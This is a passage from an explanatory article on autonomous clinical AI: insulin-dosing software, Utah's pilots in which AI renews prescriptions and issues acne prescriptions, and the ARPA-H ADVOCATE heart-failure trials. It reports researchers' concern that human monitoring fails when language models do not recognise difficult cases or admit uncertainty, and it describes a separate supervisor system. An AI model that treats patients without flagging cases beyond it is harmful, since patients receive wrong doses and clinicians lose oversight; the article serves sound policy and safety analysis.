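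| Insulin | Basal, premixed or mealtime | Basal, with or without mealtime |
| Source of the dosing rule | The clinician's plan | MODI's algorithm |
| Approval of each dose | Not required | Not required |
| Clinical evidence | No clinical testing for the clearance | Safety trial listed as enrolling, 102 patients planned |

With a continuous glucose monitor, the patient doesn't have to speak glucose readings, so the AI can't mishear them. The monitor also measures glucose overnight and after meals, so it can detect highs and lows that a patient who tests only before breakfast would miss. But the patient still has to log injections.

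The larger difference is who sets the dosing rule. If a doctor gives UpDoc a cautious plan for a frail patient, the software makes small dose changes. Pennic's account suggests that MODI itself works out how to adjust the dose, which saves the clinician some setup but means the doses reflect less of the clinician's judgment. MODI may still let clinicians set limits, though Pennic doesn't mention any.

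DreaMed's earlier product, Advisor Pro, recommended insulin changes to healthcare providers, and the FDA first authorized it through De Novo, according to Olsen in *FDA greenlights DreaMed's AI-backed insulin management tool*. Its newer product, MODI, gives recommendations to patients instead.

In its press release *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026), DreaMed called MODI the first cleared product to optimize insulin automatically from glucose-monitoring data for both basal-only and multiple-injection treatment. The reference to both treatments is important because Dexcom, which makes glucose monitors, already had clearance for software that calculates basal doses from its sensors' data. Shryock (2025) reported that clearance ten months earlier in *Dexcom Smart Basal wins FDA Clearance for Type 2 diabetes insulin support*.

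MODI's safety trial will follow patients for 13 weeks after two weeks of their usual treatment. It has no control group, so it can't show how MODI compares with usual care. The trial also includes people with type 1 diabetes, whom the clearance doesn't cover, so DreaMed may hope to use the results to expand MODI's indications.

The FDA has cleared other insulin software through the 510(k) process with data from patients. When it cleared SmartAdjust, which controls an insulin pump, for type 2 diabetes, it reviewed a study in which patients' glucose control improved compared with before the study. The study found no serious adverse events related to the software. It didn't prove that the software was better than a doctor, but it at least tested the software on the people who would use it.

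### Utah's pilots

Utah has taken a much faster route. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system covers nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

In a renewal, a human clinician has already chosen the drug and dose. The software mainly has to determine whether continuing is still safe, which can be difficult if the patient's kidney function has worsened or another doctor has added a drug since the last visit.

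Utah went further on 5 October, when a pilot began there in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first in the United States. The system chooses a treatment, as ADVOCATE's agents would, but only from a short list of products that patients apply to the skin.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that physician review loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

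The early stages can catch common problems but not rare ones. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or about 0.6 percent if they found none in 500. That evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would be poor support for letting software change heart failure drugs or insulin. A review after the fact also comes too late to keep a wrong prescription from reaching the patient.

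Utah's approach produces evidence from real patients within months, while the ADVOCATE trials won't begin until about 2028. However, counting errors doesn't show whether patients do better or worse than they would with a doctor. Finding that out requires a comparison group like the ones ARPA-H plans.

A state can change its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't exempt software from federal device law. A company selling a product like Nolla's nationwide would need to deal with other states' rules and might also need the FDA's permission.

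### The safety objections

As these projects were beginning, two University of Maryland researchers raised objections in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026). They distinguish software whose output a human checks before acting from software that works alone while humans monitor it. They compare the human monitor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student turns up at the office. Monitoring works only if the AI recognizes difficult cases and refers them to a human, but language models are much worse at admitting uncertainty than at answering medical exam questions.

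UpDoc's insulin software avoids part of this problem because fixed rules trigger the lock and the review of repeated dose cuts, so neither depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. A heart failure agent encounters many more situations that no rule covers.

ARPA-H's main answer is the supervisor, which would assess the clinical agent's uncertainty rather than leaving that to the agent. This is reasonable, but it depends on a system Stanford has yet to build. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said ADVOCATE would be critical as the agency thinks about continuous monitoring of autonomous clinical AI.

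Goodman and Morgan also worry about what happens when the software does refer a patient to a clinician. Handoffs between clinicians are already a common source of error, and a doctor may miss something important if given too little information or too much. They want studies of how an AI system should present a case. ADVOCATE will partly measure this, because ARPA-H requires the supervisor to score above 95 out of 100 for the quality of the summaries it gives clinicians.

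The American Medical Association objects more directly to the lack of a doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told the media that autonomous AI in cardiovascular care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety". He also said AI can help physicians reach more patients, and that physicians support efforts to improve access to cardiovascular treatment. The American Heart Association supports ADVOCATE but doesn't regard AI as a replacement for cardiologists.

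The sponsors reply that many patients have no cardiologist to oversee their treatment. ARPA-H attributes more than 200,000 American deaths a year to preventable effects of cardiovascular disease. These are strong reasons to act, but they don't settle how much independence the software needs. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot trial of a less autonomous approach, in which staff who aren't physicians adjust heart failure drugs with help from generative AI. This could also relieve the shortage of cardiologists while keeping a trained person between the software and the patient.

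Goodman and Morgan's remaining concern is that outside researchers can't study these products unless companies share their records, which companies may have little reason to do. ADVOCATE's teams must share data with one another and with the independent evaluator. ARPA-H strongly prefers an open-source supervisor, but Warraich expects the agents that treat patients to be proprietary.
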